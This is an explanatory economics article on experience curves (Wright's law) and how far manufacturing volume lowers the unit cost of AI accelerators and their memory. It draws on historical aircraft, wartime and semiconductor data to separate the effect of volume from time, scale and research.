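# Learning curves in AI accelerator and memory costs: how far manufacturing volume lowers unit cost

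## What an experience curve says and what an AI accelerator costs to build

Some proposals would halt the training of frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. If training stopped and manufacturers made fewer AI accelerators, the chip packages that run such models, accelerators might stop getting cheaper. Whether they would depends on how much of the past fall in cost came from the number of units made. Economists and engineers usually use an experience curve to describe how unit cost falls as more units are made.

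An experience curve, or Wright's law, is a relation in which the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula:

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(-b)

An experience curve gives the cost of unit number Q as C(Q) = C1 × Q^(-b), where Q is cumulative volume (all units made up to a given date), C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), whatever the starting volume. The percentage fall per doubling, or learning rate, is therefore 1 - 2^(-b). Older manufacturing texts often give the share of the cost that remains, so an "80% curve" there means a learning rate of 20%.

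At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and each doubling of cumulative volume multiplies unit cost by 0.8. Ten doublings, say from 1,000 units to just over a million, leave about 11% of the starting cost. The result is very sensitive to the rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of measured learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Ten doublings leave 60% of the starting cost at a 5% rate and 0.6% at a 40% rate. The paper also notes that minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no significant fall in cost over the long run. Because rates vary so much between products, one borrowed from another industry is of little use.

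### From aircraft labour to whole industries

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published the relation in 1936 in an article on the cost of airplanes. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) reports that Wright found a constant percentage fall in the cumulative average labour cost, which is the direct labour in all the aircraft built so far divided by their number. This is narrower than the result later writers often credit to him, that unit cost falls with volume. Wright's own labour curve had a learning rate of 20%. Material and overhead costs fell too, but his curve for total cost changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so total cost did not follow a single power law. Wright also assumed no major design changes during the run, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that his conjecture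 concerned a given model of airplane made by a given plant.

The formula above, which gives the cost of a single unit, is a later version that J. R. Crawford derived from aircraft production in the Second World War. American defence cost analysts now use it more often than the earlier version, which gives the average cost of all units so far, according to Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* At high volume, both versions give the same learning rate. If the average cost of Q units is C1 × Q^(-b), their total cost is C1 × Q^(1-b), and one more unit costs roughly (1-b) × C1 × Q^(-b) once Q is large. At a 20% learning rate, the latest unit then costs about 68% of the running average, and both figures fall by 20% with each doubling.

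Wright had little data. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of bomber production at Boeing, reports that one of Wright's production runs had fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Among the causes Wright listed were workers' growing proficiency, fewer disruptive changes, better tooling that let the plant employ less skilled labour, and the spreading of machine set-up time over more aircraft. The last looks more like an economy of scale, a saving that comes from a high current rate of output, regardless of how much the plant has made before. Ahern and colleagues note that such savings do not carry over from one production lot to the next. A plant that cut its output would lose them at once but might keep its know-how for some time.

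The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, extended the idea from labour in one plant to all the costs of an industry. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, recounts in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish the effect from the learning curve for labour, which he puts at 10 to 15% per doubling. BCG's main evidence came from comparing Electronic Industries Association data on semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated volume. Some prices fell steadily, by about 25% per doubling after inflation, while others stayed flat in current dollars for long periods and then began a steep decline.

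By 1968 BCG had generalised this to a fall of 20 to 30% per doubling across many industries, counting every cost of getting a product to its user, including research and advertising. The claim was much broader than the evidence. The semiconductor data were prices, from which costs had to be inferred. BCG also allowed that the decline was not automatic and depended on managers pressing for it, and Henderson later described the effect as so universal that its absence was almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding. If a missing decline can be explained that way, hardly any product could count as evidence against the theory, although the minerals and fuels that Way and colleagues mention should.

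BCG did draw one consequence that bears on a halt. On the formula alone, a drop in output cannot raise cost, because cumulative volume never shrinks. It only makes each doubling take longer. While cumulative volume grows by a steady percentage each year, cost falls by a roughly steady percentage too. Once output stops growing, the yearly decline slows and approaches zero. Suppose a factory has made a million units and makes half a million more each year. Its next three doublings take two, four and eight years. At a 20% learning rate, cost falls by about 11% a year during the first doubling, 5% a year during the second and less than 3% a year during the third.

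The predicted cost reduction depends on which units Q counts. Wright counted units of one aircraft model, and BCG counted those of a whole industry. By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware. If Q includes all of those chips, another million units is 7% of a doubling, which lowers cost by less than 2% at a 20% learning rate. If Q covers only a new model, of which the maker has so far built 1,000, the same million units is about ten doublings and lowers cost by 89%. A new accelerator inherits many manufacturing steps from the old one but changes others, so the sensible count probably lies somewhere between the two, and the formula does not determine where.

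### How manufacturers build an accelerator

An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a package that holds several pieces of silicon. Production starts with the logic die, the piece that does the calculations. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own logic dies, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, printing dozens at a time on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges around $17,500 for a wafer on its 5-nanometre process and around $20,000 on its 3-nanometre process, which were used to make the leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025. After fabrication, testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks.

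Some of the dies do not work. Yield is the share of units started that work at the end of a manufacturing step, and the cost of a working unit is the cost of a started unit divided by the yield. For example, a $17,500 wafer with room for 60 large dies gives 36 good dies at a yield of 60%, or $486 each. At 80% it gives 48, or $365 each. The cost per good die falls by a quarter, with no change to the wafer's cost or the design. Epoch AI puts typical logic yields on these advanced processes at between 50 and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies, so cost can fall a good deal as a manufacturer gains experience with a product.

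SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in separate factories. They stack dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and wire them together vertically. The stacks sit next to the logic die and feed it data fast enough to keep it computing. Accelerators need increasing amounts of HBM. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and its later B300 has 288.

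TSMC then joins logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Several packages share one wafer at this stage too. Epoch AI puts the cost of packaging per wafer at $12,000 for the older version of CoWoS and $17,000 for the version TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

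A failure during packaging costs more than a failure on the logic wafer, because it ruins both a good logic die and the memory. At a packaging yield of 95%, a manufacturer has to start about 105 packages to get 100 that work, and it pays for the memory in all 105. Final assembly and testing follow packaging. The three steps together take about eight weeks, and the manufacturer sells only the units that pass.

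### Where the money goes

Chip designers do not publish what each part costs them. Epoch AI has estimated the split for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon taken together:

| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Widest range | Share, Q4 2025 | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
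| Auxiliary parts | 15% | 11–21% | 9–10% | 7–12% |

Auxiliary parts include the substrate, the circuit board and the components that deliver power. The estimate excludes server racks, networking, cooling and buildings, so these are shares of the cost of a chip rather than a data centre.

To calculate the shares, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type the four companies produced, mostly from their revenue, with corrections for unsold stock. It dates each chip's parts to when the factories used them, eight to ten weeks before sale. It then multiplies the number of chips of each type by the cost of the parts per chip at that time, including the wafers needed per working die and the gigabytes of HBM, with an allowance for packages that fail. The prices and yields come from analysts' reports and company disclosures, and Epoch AI draws 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs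 to calculate 90% intervals.

Nvidia's accounts provide at least one outside check on the parts lists. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which companies value at what it cost to make. Dividing that sum by Epoch AI's estimated cost of an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches the number in independent reports.

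The ranges in the table are deliberately wide because they put one component at one end of its interval and every other component at the opposite end. If only the cost of memory varies, its share runs from 48 to 56% in early 2024 and from 60 to 67% at the end of 2025. Those ranges do not overlap, so the rise in memory's share is probably real. The fall in packaging's share is less certain, because its ranges on the same test, 14 to 24% and 11 to 19%, do overlap. The change in logic's share is too small to be meaningful. Even if packaging's share did fall, the amount the four companies spent on it roughly doubled, from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, as their total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion.

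Epoch AI attributes memory's growing share to the larger amount of memory in each chip, and a shortage was also pushing up memory prices. The cost of making each gigabyte could still have been falling. The table can't show whether it was, because its costs are what a company like Nvidia pays its suppliers, including the profits of TSMC and SK Hynix. An experience curve for HBM describes what SK Hynix itself spends to make a stack, which can fall during a shortage even as Nvidia pays more.

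Even so, the shares suggest that learning would matter most in memory. At the proportions of late 2025, halving the cost of logic dies would cut the parts bill by 6 or 7%, while halving the cost of memory would cut it by more than 30%. The effect of a halt on accelerator costs therefore depends heavily on memory costs, however fast TSMC improves its logic yields.

The mix of parts also makes it hard to assign accelerators a single learning rate. Harold Asher, whose 1956 study of airframe costs Colasuonno summarises, argued that if a product's cost follows Wright's law and the product is the sum of several components, the components must all have the same learning rate. For example, suppose memory is 63% of the cost and everything else is 37%, with hypothetical learning rates of 10% and 30%. The first doubling cuts total cost by about 17%, but the fifth cuts it by only 13 or 14%, because the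 fast-falling parts have become a small fraction of the total. The overall rate keeps drifting toward that of the slowest component. The parts do not even share the same Q, since phone and computer makers buy most of TSMC's advanced logic wafers and add to the experience behind them. A single rate for a whole accelerator can therefore only be an approximation, and it gets worse the further ahead it is projected.

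### Unit cost, price and price-performance

Discussions of "cheaper chips" often conflate three quantities that can move in different directions. Unit cost is what the manufacturer spends to make one working unit. Price is what the buyer pays, which is unit cost plus the seller's margin. Price-performance is the computing performance a buyer gets per dollar.

Suppose a company sells an accelerator for $20,000 that costs $5,000 to make and performs 500 trillion operations per second. Two years later it releases a successor. Better yields have cut the cost of making each chip to $4,000, intense demand has raised the price to $30,000, and a better design has raised performance to 1,500 trillion operations per second. Although the price has risen by half, the buyer now gets 50 billion operations per second for each dollar, twice as many as before. Of these changes, only the one-fifth fall in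 unit cost is the sort that Wright's law describes.

Nvidia's actual prices have followed the same course. Its flagship chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The calculation does not include what either chip cost to make. Epoch AI attributes recent advances in AI chips mainly to better architectures, denser transistors and arithmetic with less precise numbers.

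Epoch AI estimates that the parts for the H200, a later relative of the H100 with more memory, cost $3,480, or about a tenth of the H100's release price. The comparison is rough, since the two chips differ and Nvidia has to pay for design and software out of its margin, but it suggests that price depends only loosely on manufacturing cost in this market. If Nvidia kept the same margin in dollars, halving the parts bill would take only about 5% off a $34,000 price.

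Prices track costs in some markets, which is why BCG could use them as a substitute. Henderson's 1974 essay *The Experience Curve—Reviewed*, in BCG's Perspectives series, sets out the conditions. Where sellers pass on their savings, price falls in parallel with cost, and integrated circuits were one of his examples. In other markets, the leading producer holds its price while its costs fall, and its margin widens until an aggressive newcomer, or a recession that leaves factories with spare capacity, forces the price down. A learning rate estimated from prices will be too low while the price holds and too high once it starts to drop.

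Accelerators in 2024 and 2025 look more like Henderson's case of the leader with a widening margin, because the major AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. Accelerator prices are therefore poor evidence of what happened to unit cost. If a halt left the industry with spare capacity, prices might well fall even while each chip became more expensive to make.

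## Separating the effect of volume from time, scale and research

Accurate records of unit cost would still leave the main question open. If a manufacturer's accounts showed that accelerators had become cheaper to make while their number multiplied, it would be natural to conclude that volume had lowered the cost. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Unit cost fell as cumulative volume rose.
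2. Nothing else that happened in the same years explains the fall.
3. The fall in cost did not itself cause the rise in volume.

If something else explains the fall, costs could keep declining through a halt.

### Whether cost falls as volume rises

Cumulative volume never shrinks, so any cost that declines over the years will seem to decline with volume. A more informative test is whether a cost has ever risen during a long period of production. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found a clear case in American data from 1882 to 2006. The inflation-adjusted cost of building a coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise. An analyst who fitted an experience curve in 1970 would have had almost seventy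 years of falling costs to support it, but would have wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling over the next twenty years.

The efficiency of the plants followed a similar course. The earliest ones turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency grew more than tenfold over the first 80 years. Although experience kept accumulating, efficiency then stayed at 32 to 34% for about half a century because the remaining improvements to the steam cycle cost more than they saved.

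Published collections of experience curves contain few such cases, partly because of how researchers assemble them. For *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues drew on curves already in the literature and kept only technologies with growing production and a significant rate of improvement. They warn that the sample is probably strongly biased. Cost and volume do move in opposite directions for many products, but less reliably than these collections suggest.

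### How time alone can produce an experience curve

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that an experience curve can appear even if volume does nothing. Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate m simply as time passes, and that cumulative volume grows at a steady rate g:

C = C0 × e^(-mt)

Q = Q0 × e^(gt)

Here C0 and Q0 are the cost and the cumulative volume at the start. The second equation gives the time at which volume reaches Q, which is t = ln(Q/Q0) / g. Substituting that time into the first equation gives:

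C = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g, although nothing in the derivation makes cost depend on volume.

For example, suppose advances in other industries lower a product's cost by about 9.5% a year (m = 0.10), while its cumulative volume grows by 35% a year (g = 0.30). Volume doubles every 2.3 years, and cost falls by 21% in that time. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative volume on logarithmic scales will find a perfectly straight line and a learning rate of 21%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft labour, even though the true learning rate is zero.

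Past data on this product cannot show whether time or volume was responsible, but the two explanations give very different predictions if output stops growing:

| Output over the next ten years | Fall in cost if only time matters | Fall in cost if only volume matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the same rate | 63% | 63% |
| Stays at its current level | 63% | 37% |
| Drops to a tenth of its current level | 63% | 8% |

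Data on DRAM and solar panels fit Sahal's result closely. In the dataset that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues used, the recorded cost of DRAM fell at a rate m of 0.446 a year while cumulative volume grew at a rate g of 0.634, so m/g is 0.70. Estimating b directly from cost and volume gives 0.68. For solar panels, both methods give 0.38. The match is worse for wind turbines, at 0.11 and 0.07. A b of 0.68 means a learning rate of about 38%, but costs would have followed much the same curve if DRAM makers had learned nothing from production and only benefited from steady progress elsewhere.

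### Forecasts based on volume and on time

One way to try to separate these explanations is to compare how well they predict costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas using data on 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. The first was Wright's law. The second was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. (The original Moore's law was about the number of transistors on a chip.) The third, from Goddard, predicts cost from annual output alone, which attributes all cost reductions to economies of scale. The other three were variants of Wright's law that added a one-year delay, annual output or time.

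The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past cutoff year, forecast the following years with it and compared the forecasts with what happened, repeating this for every possible cutoff year. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, and its disadvantage at long horizons was only borderline statistically significant. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

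The formula that combined volume with time would have been the most useful for separating their effects on cost. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This pattern is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a formula is flexible enough to match random variation in the data. When volume and time rise together, a regression can attribute nearly all of the cost decline to either one and fit the past about equally well.

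Lafond, Bailey and colleagues worked out why the two rise together so closely even when annual output is erratic. One year's output is only a small part of the cumulative total. If output grows by 10% a year, the total is about ten times the latest year's output. A year in which the factory makes only half as much as usual still adds 5% to the total instead of 10%. They derived an approximate formula for this smoothing:

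variance of growth in cumulative volume = variance of growth in annual output × tanh(g/2)

When the growth rate g is small, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2, so at 10% a year the variance shrinks to about a twentieth. It shrinks less for products that grow faster. At DRAM's growth rate the factor is about 0.30, which should make it easier to separate the effect of volume from that of time. Even so, 37 years of production figures barely improve the fit for DRAM. A model based only on time leaves unexplained yearly changes in cost with a standard deviation of 0.383 on a logarithmic scale, while one based on cumulative volume leaves 0.380.

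Their own hindcasts, on 51 technologies, gave a similar result to the earlier test. The two laws tended to be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers supplied it with the volumes that manufacturers later produced, which a real forecaster would not know. The successful forecasts therefore lend little support to the idea that volume lowers cost, since they come mostly from periods of steady growth, when both laws predict the same thing.

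### Cheaper goods sell more

Falling costs can also make cumulative volume grow faster, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that this feedback, together with progress from other sources, makes it impossible to determine the true learning rate from cost and volume alone, and that the usual estimate will generally be too high.

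His model has two equations. Let p be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the yearly growth of output:

p = h + b × g

g = z + ε × p

The first equation divides the fall in cost between learning, which depends on growth in volume, and everything else, h. The second divides growth in sales between demand that would have grown anyway, z, and the response to lower prices. That response depends on the price elasticity ε, the percentage by which sales rise when price falls by 1%. The model assumes that prices follow costs. An analyst who compares only cost and volume will measure p/g, and solving the two equations gives:

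measured b = (h + b × z) / (z + ε × h)

Nordhaus's 2011 summary applies the formula to a case where the elasticity is 1, demand grows by 4% a year on its own, and other progress lowers cost by 1% a year. If there is no learning, the analyst still measures a b of 0.2, or a learning rate of 13%. If the true b is 0.25, the analyst measures 0.4, which overstates the learning rate as 24% instead of 16%.

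In this model, the upward bias comes from progress unrelated to volume. If h is zero, the measured b is correct however strongly buyers respond to price. In the example with no learning, setting the elasticity to zero would raise the false estimate from 0.2 to 0.25. Reverse causation makes the bias harder to correct, because the analyst would have to know the elasticity and the underlying growth in demand as well as h.

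Reverse causation biases estimates more directly when costs move irregularly. If a new material unexpectedly makes a product cheaper one year and sales jump, the data show high volume together with low cost, even after the analyst allows for a steady time trend. Thompson (2012) produced this error in a simulation where cost depended only on time and persistent random shocks, and buyers responded to price. Standard regressions still detected an effect of experience.

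Nordhaus also tried the method on real industries. For the American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007, a regression on cumulative output alone gave a b of 0.278. Adding a time trend raised it to 2.15, which implies that costs fell by 77% with every doubling. Among 34 major industries, only four had a b between 0 and 0.5 when he left out the time trend, and the estimates with and without the trend were almost uncorrelated (0.009). These industries are too broad to reveal much about learning in any one factory, but the results show how unstable the method can be when output grows smoothly.

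### A test from wartime production

To separate volume from time, a researcher needs products whose output rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to their cost. Data on American military production in the Second World War come closer to this than most commercial data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used them in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, the most thorough attempt so far to measure the causal effect of experience.

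The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them at the front, and cost came second. In 1940 the official criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942 the War Production Board had reduced them to speed of delivery, reserving the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Output also rose and fell in ways commercial output rarely does. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production drastically by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, as one would expect if the workers' accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of output.

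The researchers assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series on the labour needed per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some ships and 23 products from Ford's archives. The second gives the unit costs of 523 military products at two dates, one early in the war and one late, and includes figures from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much cost fell as cumulative volume grew, and how much it fell each month regardless of volume. The table converts their main estimates into learning rates:

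| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The study concludes that experience and time contributed roughly equally, as does the version published in 2022. If output of the hypothetical product in the earlier table were cut to a tenth, an equal split would mean its cost still fell 42% over ten years, compared with 63% if only time mattered and 8% if only volume did.

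For accelerators, the rows on unit cost and contract prices are more relevant than the labour row because they also cover materials and equipment. Their learning rates of 4 and 7% are far below the 20% often quoted from Wright. They are also less certain than the labour results, which are much more robust to controls for time. The estimate for contract prices loses statistical significance once the regression includes time, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, although the margin of error is then very wide.

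The researchers also had to estimate how many units manufacturers had made before the war. Other estimates often gave time a larger share, but no plausible one raised it above about 70%.

The cause of the time trend is unclear. Part of it could come from the war effort as a whole, because many manufacturers were expanding at once and one firm's discoveries might have helped another. When the researchers added total military production to the regressions, its effect was inconsistent and rarely significant, and the estimates for each product's own experience did not change. They also could not separate the effect of research, because they had no monthly research figures for each product.

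Wartime factories also mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, while accelerator makers replace their products every few years. Boeing's B-17 bomber kept essentially the same design after the first 134 of nearly 7,000 aircraft. The wartime results are therefore better evidence about improvement during one model's production than about improvement from one model to the next. The government also renegotiated contract prices once it knew what production had cost. This gave firms little direct reward for cutting costs, so a commercial manufacturer might learn faster.

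### Progress without commercial production

By contrast, Funk and Magee (2015) found that many technologies improved substantially even though they had not yet reached commercial production. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, this suggests that production experience is not the main source of progress at that stage, and that companies' own research and discoveries in other fields may remain the main source later.

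Laboratories make prototypes to try out ideas, and each one differs from the last. A defender of Wright's law could still count them towards cumulative volume, so that going from ten prototypes to 10,000 would be about ten doublings. But "volume" would then mean research, and the law would no longer give any reason to expect that making a million identical units will lower unit cost.

Another study that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite, by Magee and others (2016), found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. The study measured experience by the number of patents filed each year rather than by units produced, so it is not strong evidence against Wright's law. It mainly shows that costs can fall steadily even when inventive activity does not grow exponentially.

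These findings are compatible with the wartime results. Aircraft makers could cut the cost of a fixed design by building more of it, while researchers improved other technologies that were not yet on sale. Accelerators depend on both kinds of progress, because engineers develop a new chip design and manufacturing process before production starts, and the factory then improves its yield as it makes more chips. Estimating how much each contributed to past gains requires a separate calculation.

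### Learning, economies of scale and research

Even where volume lowers cost, it can do so in several ways. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on electrolysers (machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen), criticises standard experience curves for treating cumulative deployment as a stand-in for all of these ways. Different components of one product may get cheaper for different reasons.

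During steady growth, learning is as hard to separate from economies of scale, which depend on current output, as from the passage of time. If cumulative volume grows at a rate of 0.30 a year, annual output is always 30% of the total to date, so a cost curve has the same slope whether it is plotted against annual output or cumulative volume.

In the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues, Goddard's formula, which uses only annual output, made significantly worse short-term forecasts than the others. They took this as a sign that learning has an effect of its own. Because Goddard's formula was not much worse overall, they also concluded that economies of scale were important. But they note that output rarely fell by much in their data, so they could not test what happens when annual and cumulative output move differently. The wartime data included such cases, and monthly output had almost no effect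 once the researchers allowed for experience and time. This is better evidence for learning over scale, at least in aircraft and vehicle plants. It may not apply to chip factories, where expensive equipment costs nearly as much to own when idle.

Investment in equipment can also look like learning. Rapping (1965) attributed the falling labour needed to build Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War, to the shipyards' growing experience. Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and concluded that Rapping had greatly overstated learning, because labour productivity rose mostly as a result of the yards having more capital. Bahk and Gort (1993) studied individual plants and found that the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed when they accounted for the age of the equipment. This suggests that some of what looks like general progress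 over time comes from new machines.

Research is the remaining candidate. Energy economists often try to isolate it with a two-factor learning curve, which adds accumulated research spending, R, to Wright's formula:

C = C1 × Q^(-b) × R^(-a)

The exponent a measures how much cost falls as research accumulates, and b measures the effect of volume with research held constant. Leaving out research can make learning look much stronger than it is. Suppose b is 0.15, a is 0.30 and research spending accumulates half as fast as volume. An ordinary experience curve will then show an exponent of 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.30. An analyst using that curve would report a learning rate of 19%, although volume by itself lowers cost by only 10% per doubling.

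Two-factor curves have the same weakness as the formula that combines volume and time. Research spending tends to grow along with volume, so the regression has trouble separating their effects. Studies of energy technologies reviewed by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give mixed results. Papineau (2006) found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience for renewable energy. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) saw similarly large changes in some of their regressions. In those that included research, however, the time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable. This suggests that much of the effect other studies attribute to time may come from research, and that volume still has some effect after accounting for research.

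Research does not always lower unit cost, either. Dosi and colleagues (2017) studied firms in India and found that in research-intensive sectors, unit costs tended to rise with cumulative output. They had not adjusted the costs for quality, and research probably made the products better and more expensive to produce. An experience curve fitted to the cost of each accelerator would not capture that kind of improvement, and one fitted to the cost of computing would make it look like an effect of manufacturing.

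### When sales pay for research

People who believe volume matters can accept most of this and still argue that volume is the underlying cause. A company will spend more on research into a cheaper process if it expects to use that process on millions of units. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) found evidence for this in the chemical industry. Costs tracked production experience most closely for products where the company had run research projects on the manufacturing process. They argue that production experience shapes how much a company expects to make in future, and so how much it gains from research.

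The wartime study already partly allows for this, because its estimate for experience includes any research that grew along with a product's own output. Adding the effect of that research to the half that the study attributes to experience would count it twice.

The reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim that volume itself lowers cost. If sales matter because they pay for research, a government or a company with other profitable products could fund the same research without those sales. Making more units without doing the research would do little to lower unit cost. The learning rate would also depend on how much of its revenue the company spent on research and how productive that research was, so it would not be a fixed property of the product.

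The argument also replaces past volume with expected future volume. Cumulative volume never falls, but expected sales can collapse in a day, and companies may then cut research budgets long before the slowdown appears in production figures. A chip company that expected a halt to last a year might keep its research teams, while one that expected it to be permanent might let them go, even if both had made the same number of chips.

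## Measured learning rates in chip manufacturing

Chip makers rarely disclose what their products cost to make, so economists have inferred nearly all published learning rates for semiconductors from prices. The best known is 28%, which many authors have treated as a fact about the industry.

### Where the 28% figure comes from

In 1988 the economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman used a learning rate of 28% in a simulation of trade in memory chips. They took it from a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress. The report's chapter on *Electronics Technology* gives the rate as typical of integrated circuits. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced the agency's figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce. The department had used annual data for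 1964 to 1975 from a newsletter that Morgan Stanley published in 1976. Over those years, the average price of an integrated circuit fell by 28% after inflation with each doubling of cumulative volume.

The 28% fall in price per doubling of output comes from correlating average price with total output, with no allowance for anything else that might have lowered prices. Irwin and Klenow also point out that the data probably covered only American production. If foreign output was growing faster, world volume doubled more often than American volume, and the fall per doubling of world volume was smaller than 28%. The data were old, and nothing in them showed that different kinds of chip had the same learning rate.

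Leading chips had about 60 components in 1965 and 32,000 in 1975, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003). An average price per circuit does not account for that change. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the decline in price to better equipment, closer process control, smoother work flows and design changes, as well as to the workforce's experience.

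Other early estimates varied widely, and most relied on very few observations. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1977 study for the Federal Trade Commission that found a 24% learning rate from nine years of data on digital circuits. Andrew Dick found 19% for 1-kilobit DRAM, from seven observations, and only 7% for the 4-kilobit generation that followed, from six. Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM once he controlled for current output and time.

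### Inferring cost from price

Irwin and Klenow had much better data. The research firm Dataquest supplied quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of DRAM, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, each with four times the capacity of the last. The data included shipments by each of 32 companies that sold memory on the open market and the average price of each type of chip, but no costs.

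Price can fall faster than cost as a chip matures, because as many as 20 competitors may join the company that first made it. To allow for this, Irwin and Klenow assumed that each company chose its output while taking its rivals' output as given, and that all of them sold at the same price. Economists call this Cournot competition, and it implies a simple relation:

c = P × (1 - s/ε)

Here c is the company's inferred cost, P is the price, s is its market share and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which they set at 1.8. A company with 90% of the market has an inferred cost of half the price, and one with 18% has an inferred cost of 90% of the price. If the price drops from $20 to $5 while a company's share shrinks from 90% to 18%, its inferred cost falls from $10 to $4.50, a decline of 55%, compared with 75% for the price.

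The inferred cost is what the company spends on a chip minus what the experience of making it will save on later chips. Irwin and Klenow call this dynamic marginal cost. If a chip costs $10 to make now but the experience will save $3 later, a far-sighted company treats the cost as $7 and may sell the chip at $8. Irwin and Klenow estimated the learning rate once for current cost and once on the simpler assumption that dynamic marginal cost follows the experience curve. Both methods gave an average of 20%. The simpler method estimated spillovers between companies much more precisely, but it may overstate them and understate learning.

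The result hardly depends on the elasticity. Elasticities of 1.4 and 2.2 give average learning rates of 19.6% and 20.1%. The assumption that the companies had spare capacity is more fragile, because when every factory is full, scarcity sets the price and the formula no longer gives the true cost. Chip factories ran at 43 to 78% of capacity between 1978 and 1992, so the assumption was reasonable for most of that period. It would be a bad assumption for accelerators during the shortages of 2024 and 2025.

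Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the effect on 64- and 256-kilobit DRAM was equivalent to a rise of about 25% in Japanese producers' costs. An enforced cut in supply raises prices even if chips take no more labour or silicon to make, so anyone who infers cost from price may mistake the increase for a loss of efficiency, and could easily make the same mistake after a halt.

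### Learning from other companies

Irwin and Klenow also studied how much companies learned from each other's production. They defined a company's experience as its own cumulative volume plus a fraction of every other company's, with separate fractions for companies in the same country and abroad. A fraction of zero would mean companies learned nothing from each other, and a fraction of one would mean they learned as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own.

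The estimates averaged 0.28 for companies in the same country and 0.32 for those abroad. A company therefore learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another company, and national borders made no measurable difference. Irwin and Klenow also found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others, contrary to what many American commentators believed at the time.

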